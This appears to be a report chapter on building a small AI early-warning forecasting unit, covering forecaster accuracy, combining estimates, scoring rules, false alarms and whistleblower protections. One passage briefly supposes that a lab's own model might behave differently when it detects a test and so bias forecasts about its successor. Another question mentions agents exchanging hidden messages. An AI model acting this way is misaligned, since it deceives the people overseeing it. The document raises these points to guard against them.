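Random assignment makes the results for training and teams strong evidence. Training produced a gain of 6 to 12 per cent in each of the tournament's four years. The superforecasters' result is harder to interpret, because it combines their ability with the effect of working alongside other good forecasters. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. But their results did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if they had merely been lucky.

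A unit's short-range questions, such as whether any model will complete a particular cyber range by June, are much like the tournament's. They have a deadline and a clear answer, and new evidence arrives every week. The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for much more than a year. Skill does seem to help people forecast somewhat further ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

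The biggest difference is that most things in world politics don't change within three months, so a cautious forecaster scores well. One question in the tournament was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill somebody by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent, the usual rate for such events, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. Trained teams had an error score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One bad result doesn't show that their method was wrong, but a warning unit exists to warn of such events, and a good average score can hide how badly its forecasters do on them.

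### Experts and generalists on AI questions

The often-repeated claim that superforecasters were 30 per cent more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret information comes from a comparison with an internal prediction market. It is unclear whether that market represented the analysts' best judgement.

Better evidence on AI comes from 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology about risks to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 questions that have resolved. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate.

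Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Across this and three other AI tests, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. The same unexpected improvement in language models probably decided all four questions, so they don't count as four independent victories for the experts. A minister would also take little comfort from the experts' higher figures, because the experts still thought the outcome unlikely.

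Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat a simple formula that continued the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. The result still suggests that the unit should draw the trend line first, then ask its technical staff why the trend might break and its forecasters how much to adjust the forecast.

The institute also found no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on the long-run risks. A unit therefore can't settle an argument about AI in 2040 by checking whose recent short-run forecasts were most accurate.

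A small unit can use an existing panel of forecasters instead of assembling its own. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that ask computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that one wave asked how much AI would speed up AI research, which is one of the most important questions for a warning unit.

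One survey question asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose each of several scenarios, but the first report presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. These differ because a person may be sure that AI will progress quickly and still expect half of their colleagues to disagree. A reader pointed out the error, and comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thank the institute for correcting it. Since even a specialist organisation can make this mistake, a unit of seven should have somebody outside the team read each question before anyone answers it.

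### What five to ten people can cover

No study has compared mixes of staff in AI warning units, so the table below comes from reasoning about the failures described in earlier sections.

| Skill | What the person does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training models | Judges whether a new method will work on a larger scale | The unit watches computing power and overlooks a better method |
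| Evaluation | Checks harnesses, token budgets and cheating | A change in the test looks like a change in the model |
| Forecasting | Writes questions, combines estimates, keeps the records | Nobody can tell later whether the unit was any good |
| A threat field, such as cyber or biology | Works out what an attacker could do with a new ability | A hospital receives a test score it can't use |
| Writing for decision-makers | Turns the forecast into a choice for a named person | The warning arrives and nobody knows what to decide |

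If the unit has five people, one for each skill, it loses a skill whenever someone resigns or goes on holiday. Ten people would provide a second person for each skill, but it is cheaper to hire seven people who each have two of the skills. Each skill is then covered by nearly three people on average.

Even ten people can't follow cyber, biology and chemistry in depth. The host should pick the field in which it could do most with a warning and put specialists in the others on contract, with their security clearances arranged in advance. The unit can't keep watch around the clock either. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about four and a half people, before allowing for illness. Whoever runs the host's automated monitors should therefore handle dynamic warning.

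### Rotation, and people who all agree

Knowledge of how to train models goes out of date fastest. Someone who left a laboratory in early 2024 may never have worked on a reasoning model. This is a reason to fill the technical posts with people who stay for perhaps 18 months and then return to research.

Long experience of forecasting may not add much accuracy. In the later years of the Good Judgment Project, returning forecasters were not significantly more accurate than newcomers with the same training. Continuity matters more for the unit's records. A team of seven that loses a quarter of its members each year will have about two of the original seven left after four years, and they may be the only people who remember why the unit dropped an indicator. So the head, the main forecaster and the writer should probably stay for years while the others rotate. The unit should pay for the rotating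 posts itself, given what happened to the American warning staff that borrowed its people. A researcher who expects to return to a laboratory also shouldn't make the final decision on a warning about that laboratory.

The people most eager to join such a unit are likely to think powerful AI is coming soon. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Evidence alone therefore won't make up for one-sided hiring. Sarma and colleagues suggest bringing in economists, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, and finding out whether a disagreement is about facts, theories or values.

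The cost of like-mindedness is easy to calculate. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as good as that of

*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.2, eight people are worth about 3.3. If they all read the same blogs and the correlation is 0.6, they are worth about 1.5, and the host is paying eight salaries for them.

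Before making job offers, the head could ask each candidate for probabilities on ten AI questions and avoid hiring seven people from the same end of the range. The aim is to have at least two people who sincerely hold each view that might turn out to be right. The unit doesn't need equal numbers of optimists and sceptics about the pace of AI, since the sceptics' recent record is worse.

### The UK AI Security Institute

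AISI is the best example of a government competing with laboratories for these people. It began in 2023 as a task force with £100 million, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. Its job adverts that year offered researchers between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of the scale, more than half of the pay was an allowance for technical skills, added to an ordinary civil-service salary. A government that can't change its pay scales may be able to add a similar allowance.

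The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Leading laboratories can still pay several times as much once shares are included, but the institute can offer the chance to study several companies' models and to advise a government.

Outsiders can see who has joined more easily than who has left, and growth can hide high turnover. An institute of 100 people that hires 50 in a year and ends with 125 has lost 25 people, equal to a quarter of its original staff. A host that copies the British model should count departures and ask where people went.

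A warning unit of seven people at the middle of the pay scale would cost just over £1 million a year, less than 2 per cent of AISI's 2025 budget. This assumes that pensions, taxes and overheads add 40 per cent to salaries. The cyber trend has already overtaken AISI's tests, so this seems a small price for giving staff the time and the duty to forecast.

### From private estimates to one number

The method below closely follows IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Australian researchers refined in the same American programme as the Good Judgment Project. Suppose the question is whether any model will complete a certain cyber range by 30 June.

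Everyone first reads the same short file containing the trend line and the latest test results. Each person then privately writes down a probability, the main reason for it and what would change their mind. Suppose seven people write 5, 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60 per cent. If the head of the unit had said 12 first, anyone who heard it might have written something close to 12.

The group then talks to share information, not to reach agreement. A moderator shows the estimates without names and asks for the strongest argument for 5 and for 60, and the head speaks last. The person who wrote 60 may have seen partial scores that weren't in the file.

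Everyone then writes a second private estimate. If these are 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 25 and 55, the unit reports the median, 18. The mean would be 22 because of the single estimate of 55. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, compares the two methods on human forecasts. The median's error was about 1 per cent lower than the mean's for superforecasters and 9 per cent lower for the public. So the choice matters little in a skilled team, and a median is simple to explain.

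The Good Judgment Project's best formula gave more weight to accurate people and recent forecasts, then pushed the combined figure away from 50 per cent. The last step makes sense when each person has seen only part of the evidence, because if they agree, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any of them has alone. A small unit should be wary of this step, because members who have all read the same file have little reason to be much more confident together than apart. Squaring the odds, for example, would turn a 20 per cent forecast into 6 per cent.

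Finally, the unit records the dissent. The person who forecast 55 per cent writes two or three sentences on what they think the others are missing and what they would expect to see first if their own forecast is right. These sentences go on the first page of the forecast with the number. Someone must also be responsible for the question and review it every week. In the tournament, forecasts of 100 per cent made early in a question's life were right only about 70 per cent of the time, mainly because people didn't return to revise them.

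In the tournament, people who talked to each other did better than people who worked alone, and people who only saw others' estimates came in between. The tournament did not test whether team members should write down their own numbers before talking. That advice comes from other research, which found that group members tend to repeat what everyone already knows and follow whoever speaks first.

### Sincere dissent, assigned dissent and analytic techniques

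Israel's review department assigns people to disagree, but experiments suggest that real disagreement helps more. In 2002 the psychologist Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues put 201 managers and employees into groups of three to make a business decision. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one member had preferred a different one. Half of the groups used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already favour, and a real difference of opinion reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

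Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported something similar in 2001. A person who sincerely held a minority view led others to think of more original arguments than someone playing the part did. People who faced the role-player were more inclined to think up further support for their own position. These were short exercises, mostly among strangers, so they don't show what happens when the same person objects every week for three years. Still, an analysis of earlier experiments found that groups with an assigned devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply received an expert's recommendation. If all seven members of a unit give nearly the same number, appointing someone to argue against it is an easy precaution.

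Intelligence agencies also teach structured techniques. In the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists all the explanations, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it. David Mandel, Mandeep Dhami and colleagues tested this on 50 intelligence analysts, in a task where the right probabilities were known. Half had just been trained in the technique and were told to use it. The trained analysts were slightly less accurate than the others, and many skipped some steps. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities so that they added up to 100 per cent, and then averaging them across people, cut the error by 61 per cent.

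This was one task with a small sample, and the technique may still help analysts explain their reasoning to readers. But a founder with one week for training should spend it on probability and combining estimates.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have recently become serious competitors to human forecasters. In the first months of 2026, Metaculus had ten professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answer the same 99 questions. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points, a margin small enough that it could be due to chance. Professionals had won a similar contest in 2025 by 20 points. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reported.

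The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a similar claim about the institute's own test, which uses questions nobody can yet answer. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is fair. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that most of the questions resolved so far have short horizons. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with an AI forecasting firm and so has the opposite interest, also describes tournaments like the cup as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

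A more technical criticism, and one that matters more to a warning unit, is that some of the skill forecasters appear to show on ForecastBench may be skill at using a price. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters can see the current price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, after allowing for the number of attempts, none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten the price they were shown. No market exists for most of the questions a warning unit asks.

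It is also unclear how well AI handles the conditional questions that decision-makers most need answered, such as how much a three-month delay would reduce the risk of an attack. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions about a year ago, and that experts still think AI trails the best human forecasters.

Even so, a new unit should use AI tools. According to Telling the Future, an AI agent can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week, and one agent read Amharic election results to answer a question about Ethiopia. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. It also reports that the better bots cost about $1.40 a question to run in late 2025. At that price a unit could update 200 forecasts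 every week for under $15,000 a year, and a team of seven could not update that many by hand. In April 2025, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy found in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* that no AI system could reliably predict political crises, but they saw promise in using AI to track indicators and to sketch possible outcomes just after a shock.

### Using AI to forecast AI

AI forecasters are trained on data about older and weaker systems, so they may underestimate the next generation of models, as people have. Their instructions can make this worse. Metaculus told its own bots to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time", which is good advice for questions about treaties but not for questions about cyber scores in 2026. The unit should rewrite such prompts for AI questions and check whether the answers improve.

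Testing forecasters on past events is difficult because people can't forget what happened last year, and neither can a model whose training data include it. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites research in which models told to ignore certain information still gave very different forecasts from models that never had it. The unit can therefore trust scores only on questions that were still open when the model answered.

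Agreement between models can also mislead. Brenner (2026) argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that surprise would become more likely if competing AI systems inside a government did reach a consensus. Models from different companies learn from much the same text, so the formula for correlated forecasters applies to them too. Metaculus found little difference between combining forecasts from two bots and from ten, and worse results from much larger groups.

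A unit inside a laboratory also faces a conflict of interest if it asks the laboratory's own model whether that model's successor will be dangerous. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test might bias a forecast that could delay its successor. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the unit can easily guard against it by using models from at least two developers and keeping one open model on its own machines. Staff can also use the open model to analyse confidential test results without sending them to a rival company, and it will keep running if a developer pauses its best models after an incident, when the unit will be busiest.

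The staff should write their first estimates before they see the AI forecast, because people who see a confident number first will move towards it. They should then discuss the AI forecast and its reasons alongside their own, and count it once in the median however many bots produced it. If the unit also records the staff's first estimates, then after a hundred resolved questions it can compare the accuracy of the people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and change the weight it gives to each.

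## What would make forecasters willing to warn?

A unit with good forecasters and a sound way of combining their estimates can still send its host numbers that are too low. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a dangerous gain this year but writes 1 per cent, while a colleague writes 5. Usually the event doesn't happen, so the first seems to have been right and the colleague looks a little excitable. Forecasters who warn can also miss a promotion or lose their job.

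### Scores for rare events

Scoring ought to help, since a forecaster whose standing depends on accuracy has a reason to write an honest number. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. (The Good Judgment Project added up the squared errors for both possible answers, so its scores are twice as large.) If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster writes *q*, the expected score is

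*p(1 − p) + (q − p)²*

The first part is unavoidable bad luck. The second is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so honest forecasts score best on average.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. OpenAI averages the same quantity over tokens in its perplexity series. The table compares the two scores when the true chance is 5 per cent a year.

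| Score | Forecast | No event | Event | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| Brier | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0491 |
| Logarithmic | 5% | 0.051 | 3.00 | 0.199 |
| Logarithmic | 1% | 0.010 | 4.61 | 0.240 |

If a forecaster believes the risk is 5 per cent but reports 1 per cent, their expected Brier score is only 3 per cent worse, because the two figures are four percentage points apart. The difference matters more to a host deciding how much to spend on its defences, because one risk is five times the other. The logarithmic score depends on ratios, so the same understatement makes the expected score 21 per cent worse. The logarithmic score also penalises false certainty much more heavily. If the event happens, a forecaster who reported 0 gets an infinite penalty, so a host that uses this score should set a minimum forecast of perhaps 0.1 per cent.

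But under either score, the forecaster who wrote 1 per cent still does better in the 19 years out of 20 when nothing happens. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is 60 per cent, and many people don't stay in a job that long. A manager who gives a bonus each December to whoever scored best on this question will nearly always reward somebody who understated the risk.

### When is a warning worth acting on?

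When dangerous gains are rare, it is normal for most of a unit's warnings to be false alarms, though many hosts would see this as incompetence. Suppose a dangerous gain arrives in 5 per cent of quarters. The unit warns before 80 per cent of these gains and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other quarters. In 1,000 quarters there would be 50 gains, 40 of them with a warning, and 95 false alarms. Of the 135 warnings, 40 would be correct, or about 30 per cent. The warnings are still informative, because the chance of a gain rises from 5 to about 30 per cent after a warning and falls to about 1 per cent without one.

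Whether 30 per cent is enough depends on what is at stake. If acting costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, it is worthwhile on average when

*probability of the event > C / L*

Suppose a group of hospitals can spend £2 million on emergency repairs and extra staff to prevent a cyberattack that would cost it £20 million. Its threshold for acting is a 10 per cent chance of an attack, so it should act on a 30 per cent warning even though the warning is probably false. If it acts on every warning, the precautions and the attacks the unit misses will together cost it an average of £470,000 a quarter. Doing nothing would cost an average of £1 million a quarter, and taking the precautions every quarter would cost £2 million.

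This assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If the repairs prevent only half of it, the threshold rises to 20 per cent and the hospitals should still act. If they prevent a quarter, the threshold rises to 40 per cent and the money is better spent elsewhere.

The rule also assumes that whoever pays for the precautions would otherwise suffer the loss. Suppose a developer could prevent the same attack by delaying a release, at a cost of £2 million, but would bear only £4 million of the damage. Its own threshold would be 50 per cent, so it might ignore a warning that the public would want it to act on.

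Readers have different thresholds for acting, so a unit should send them a probability as well as an alarm. It should also agree with its host at the start of the year on how many warnings are likely to be false. If everybody expects seven in ten to be false, the seventh false alarm won't cause a scandal.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Most of the evidence comes from weather warnings, and it is mixed. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found more deaths in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share went with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although residents had little idea how often their local warnings were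 wrong.

JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) found almost the opposite in surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. People who thought more of the warnings were false were more likely to take shelter. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996, and found that a needless evacuation for the first had little effect on whether residents left for the second.

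Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect more directly in 2015. Participants in their experiment received a computer's advice and decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of frost helped more, as they followed the advice more often and made better decisions. This is the best experimental support for putting a number in a warning, although the participants did not have to justify their decisions to a board.

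False alarms probably do more harm when they come many times a day. In a study of an American children's hospital, nurses responded more slowly to a patient's monitor if it had given more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. OpenAI's staff, who have half an hour to check an alert from the company's automated monitors, could develop the same habit. A unit that sends ministers four warnings a year is closer to the hurricane forecasters, but ministers are better than the public at remembering who was wrong.

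In the spring of 1973, the Israeli army's chief of staff feared an attack and partly mobilised, while the head of military intelligence thought war unlikely. No attack came, so the intelligence chief's reputation rose. A few months later he again judged war unlikely, and Egypt and Syria attacked in October.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact with METR for the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and that Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

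OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct in which the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Its security staff asked to see their phones and found some of the three had used disappearing messages. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the messaging app, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

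All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak, whose job was to communicate with METR, says OpenAI told him the reason was how he did so, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Wang says the company told her it was because she had opened an executive's email. She had access to the inbox from earlier recruiting work, had asked the company to remove that access, and says she reported the mistake at once. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

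Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI retaliated. A company whose designs are worth billions has to be able to dismiss people who leak them, and it may have good reasons not to publish evidence about individuals. But Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that if OpenAI had retaliated, it would have strong reasons not to admit it. Its denial therefore does little to reassure the remaining staff. Korbak, who is a party to the dispute, says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that at the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers.

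OpenAI had tolerated frightening forecasts. On 10 September Balesni, still an employee, posted that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The trouble arose from contact with outsiders who were examining the evidence. If staff learn from this that they may predict disaster in general terms but should be careful with details, an early-warning unit will get few useful observations among the many opinions it hears.

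### Equity, loyalty and fame

A forecaster may keep quiet even if she thinks retaliation is unlikely. Suppose she would lose $2 million in shares if the company dismissed her, and she puts the chance of dismissal for a blunt warning at 5 per cent. The expected cost to her is $100,000, while nearly all the benefit of the warning goes to other people.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares when he left OpenAI in 2024, because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

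Jacob Coxon gave up shares when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He left after four months, and the company's shares start to vest only after six, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and Zvi later noted that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade.

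He also said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He was forecasting where competition would lead, so there was no breach for anyone to investigate. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Anthropic replied that it would keep testing its models aggressively for dangerous abilities and was interested in working with the industry on the pace of releases.

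Loyalty may keep more forecasters from warning than money does. A laboratory forecaster's warning could delay a year of work by engineers she eats lunch with and may hope to work with next. Government staff who want a laboratory job later have the same problem to a lesser degree.

Forecasters also have incentives to exaggerate the danger. Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views, and American lawmakers called for new rules within days. Nothing suggests that he exaggerated, but other researchers have now seen how much attention a frightening resignation can get. Safety charities find it easier to raise money when the danger seems close, and a warning unit that has reported nothing for three years will struggle to defend its budget.

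Scoring exposes exaggeration much faster than understatement. A forecaster who writes 20 per cent when the true chance is 5 gets a worse Brier score than a colleague who writes 5 in 19 years out of 20. A unit that publishes scored forecasts therefore has reasonable protection against alarmists, as long as their predictions have dates. It has less protection against a forecast like Hubinger's, which will take ten years to resolve and which nobody would be left to score if it came true.

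### Does the law protect a forecast?

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report that somebody has broken a rule. A forecaster may have no broken rule to report, because building a model that will probably be dangerous next spring is often legal.

California's frontier AI law goes further than most. According to the text on FindLaw, it forbids a developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe this. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

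The law can cover a forecast, because a risk is something that may not happen. For example, it might protect a forecaster who has partial test scores suggesting that her employer's next model will help people make a biological weapon. But it isn't clear whether a 5 per cent chance is "material", or whether an unfinished model already poses the danger. The law probably wouldn't cover a forecast about another company's model, because the danger has to come from the employer's own activities.

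The law also protects only certain employees, and only when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers or colleagues with authority to investigate. Talking to a journalist or to METR isn't protected. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* explains that covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes the unit's own forecasters but not an engineer who tells them about something odd in a training run. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. Evaluation companies get no protection either, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

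Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who reasonably suspect that a breach has happened or is very likely to happen. A forecaster in Europe is therefore protected if she predicts that her employer will break the law, but not if she predicts that it will lawfully build something dangerous.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is the proposal that would help forecasters most. It would cover current and former staff and contractors of AI companies across the United States. Sayidali and colleagues stress that it would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. They give the example of an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and told a government body. They argue that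 it is unclear whether existing law would protect that person, whereas courts have applied the bill's standard to federal employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe first.

The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent in late September, but that it was still pending in November 2026. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the start of December.

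Under either standard, the forecaster has to be specific. "The next model worries me" would probably fail. She would have a better case with a memo that names the training run, the ability, the date, the probability and the test scores behind it. A unit needs that kind of memo anyway to score its forecasts later. But these laws mostly help after the employer has retaliated, and a lawsuit lasts much longer than the six weeks before a release, so the host's own rules matter more for the day-to-day decision to speak up.

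### Better incentives inside the unit

The easiest improvement is to score forecasters on many questions instead of one. Suppose the unit answers 100 separate questions in a year, each with a true chance of 5 per cent. About 74 per cent of the time, an honest forecaster would get a better total Brier score than one who always writes 1 per cent. The honest forecaster would get a worse score about 12 per cent of the time and tie otherwise. On a single question, the honest forecaster would get the better score only 5 per cent of the time.

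The questions should be about steps towards the feared event, such as whether an open model will finish half of a cyber range by March, or whether any developer will report agents exchanging hidden messages. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but a single advance in training can decide many AI questions at once. The unit should therefore spread its questions over several abilities and dates, and keep its scores for years.

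Scores still depend a good deal on luck, so the host should also judge the forecaster's reasoning. People find this hard to do fairly once they know what happened. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision lower when told it had turned out badly. A reviewer should therefore grade the file before learning the outcome, checking whether the forecaster began with a sensible base rate, looked for contrary evidence and revised the estimate when new results came in.

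Good evidence supports judging forecasters on both their results and their reasoning. Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned over a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their results, their reasoning, both or neither. Those who answered only for results forecast more accurately than those who answered only for reasoning, but the second group shared knowledge in ways that were more useful to others. The group that answered for both got some of each benefit. A small unit needs its members to share what they know, so it should judge them on both, but it shouldn't excuse years of bad forecasts because the memos explaining them are well written.

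Near misses provide evidence of risk before a disaster happens, but managers tend to count them as successes. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a space mission that had escaped a serious problem by luck. The ratings were much closer to those for a manager whose mission had gone well than to those for one whose mission had failed. The outage that OpenAI's agents caused in early July 2026 was a near miss, and a required review before testing resumed might have connected it with the signs from May.

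American aviation shows how to get people to report mistakes. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. Their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. A laboratory could likewise have staff send reports to someone with no power to discipline them, and promise not to punish honest mistakes that they report promptly. The promise couldn't cover deliberate leaks, so the rules would have to define those exactly.

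The most practical lesson of the OpenAI dismissals is that staff need clear rules for dealing with outside auditors, which Korbak wants companies to write. The rules should list the approved channels, the subjects that are off limits and a person who can answer questions about doubtful cases the same day. Before a host dismisses a forecaster, it should give its reasons in writing to the forecaster and to an independent board member. That director could check the reasons without publishing anything secret, which would reassure colleagues more than an unsigned denial.

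A single fixed term protects the unit's head from the slower pressure to win reappointment. The head of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, serves one 15-year term and so never has to please anyone to win another. Fifteen years is too long in a field where technical knowledge dates so quickly, but a single five-year term, with pay guaranteed if the host ends it early without cause, would have much the same effect. The unit also needs a fixed budget, since a host that can't remove the head can still dissolve the team, as OpenAI has done with several teams. A head with secure tenure can also become lazy, which is another reason to keep scoring the forecasts.

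Pay is the last of these problems and perhaps the most expensive to fix. A forecaster with $1 million in her employer's shares loses $50,000 if her warning delays a release and the price falls by 5 per cent. The shares also give her some reason to fear a catastrophe that would ruin the company, but she can't lose more than they are worth, however many other people are harmed. A laboratory should therefore pay the unit's members in cash, buy out the shares they already hold and keep release dates out of their bonuses. It will probably have to offer higher salaries to people who could have had shares elsewhere. A unit outside the laboratories should have a grant that lasts several years and doesn't depend on how many alarms the unit raises, so that it can report a quiet year without losing funding.
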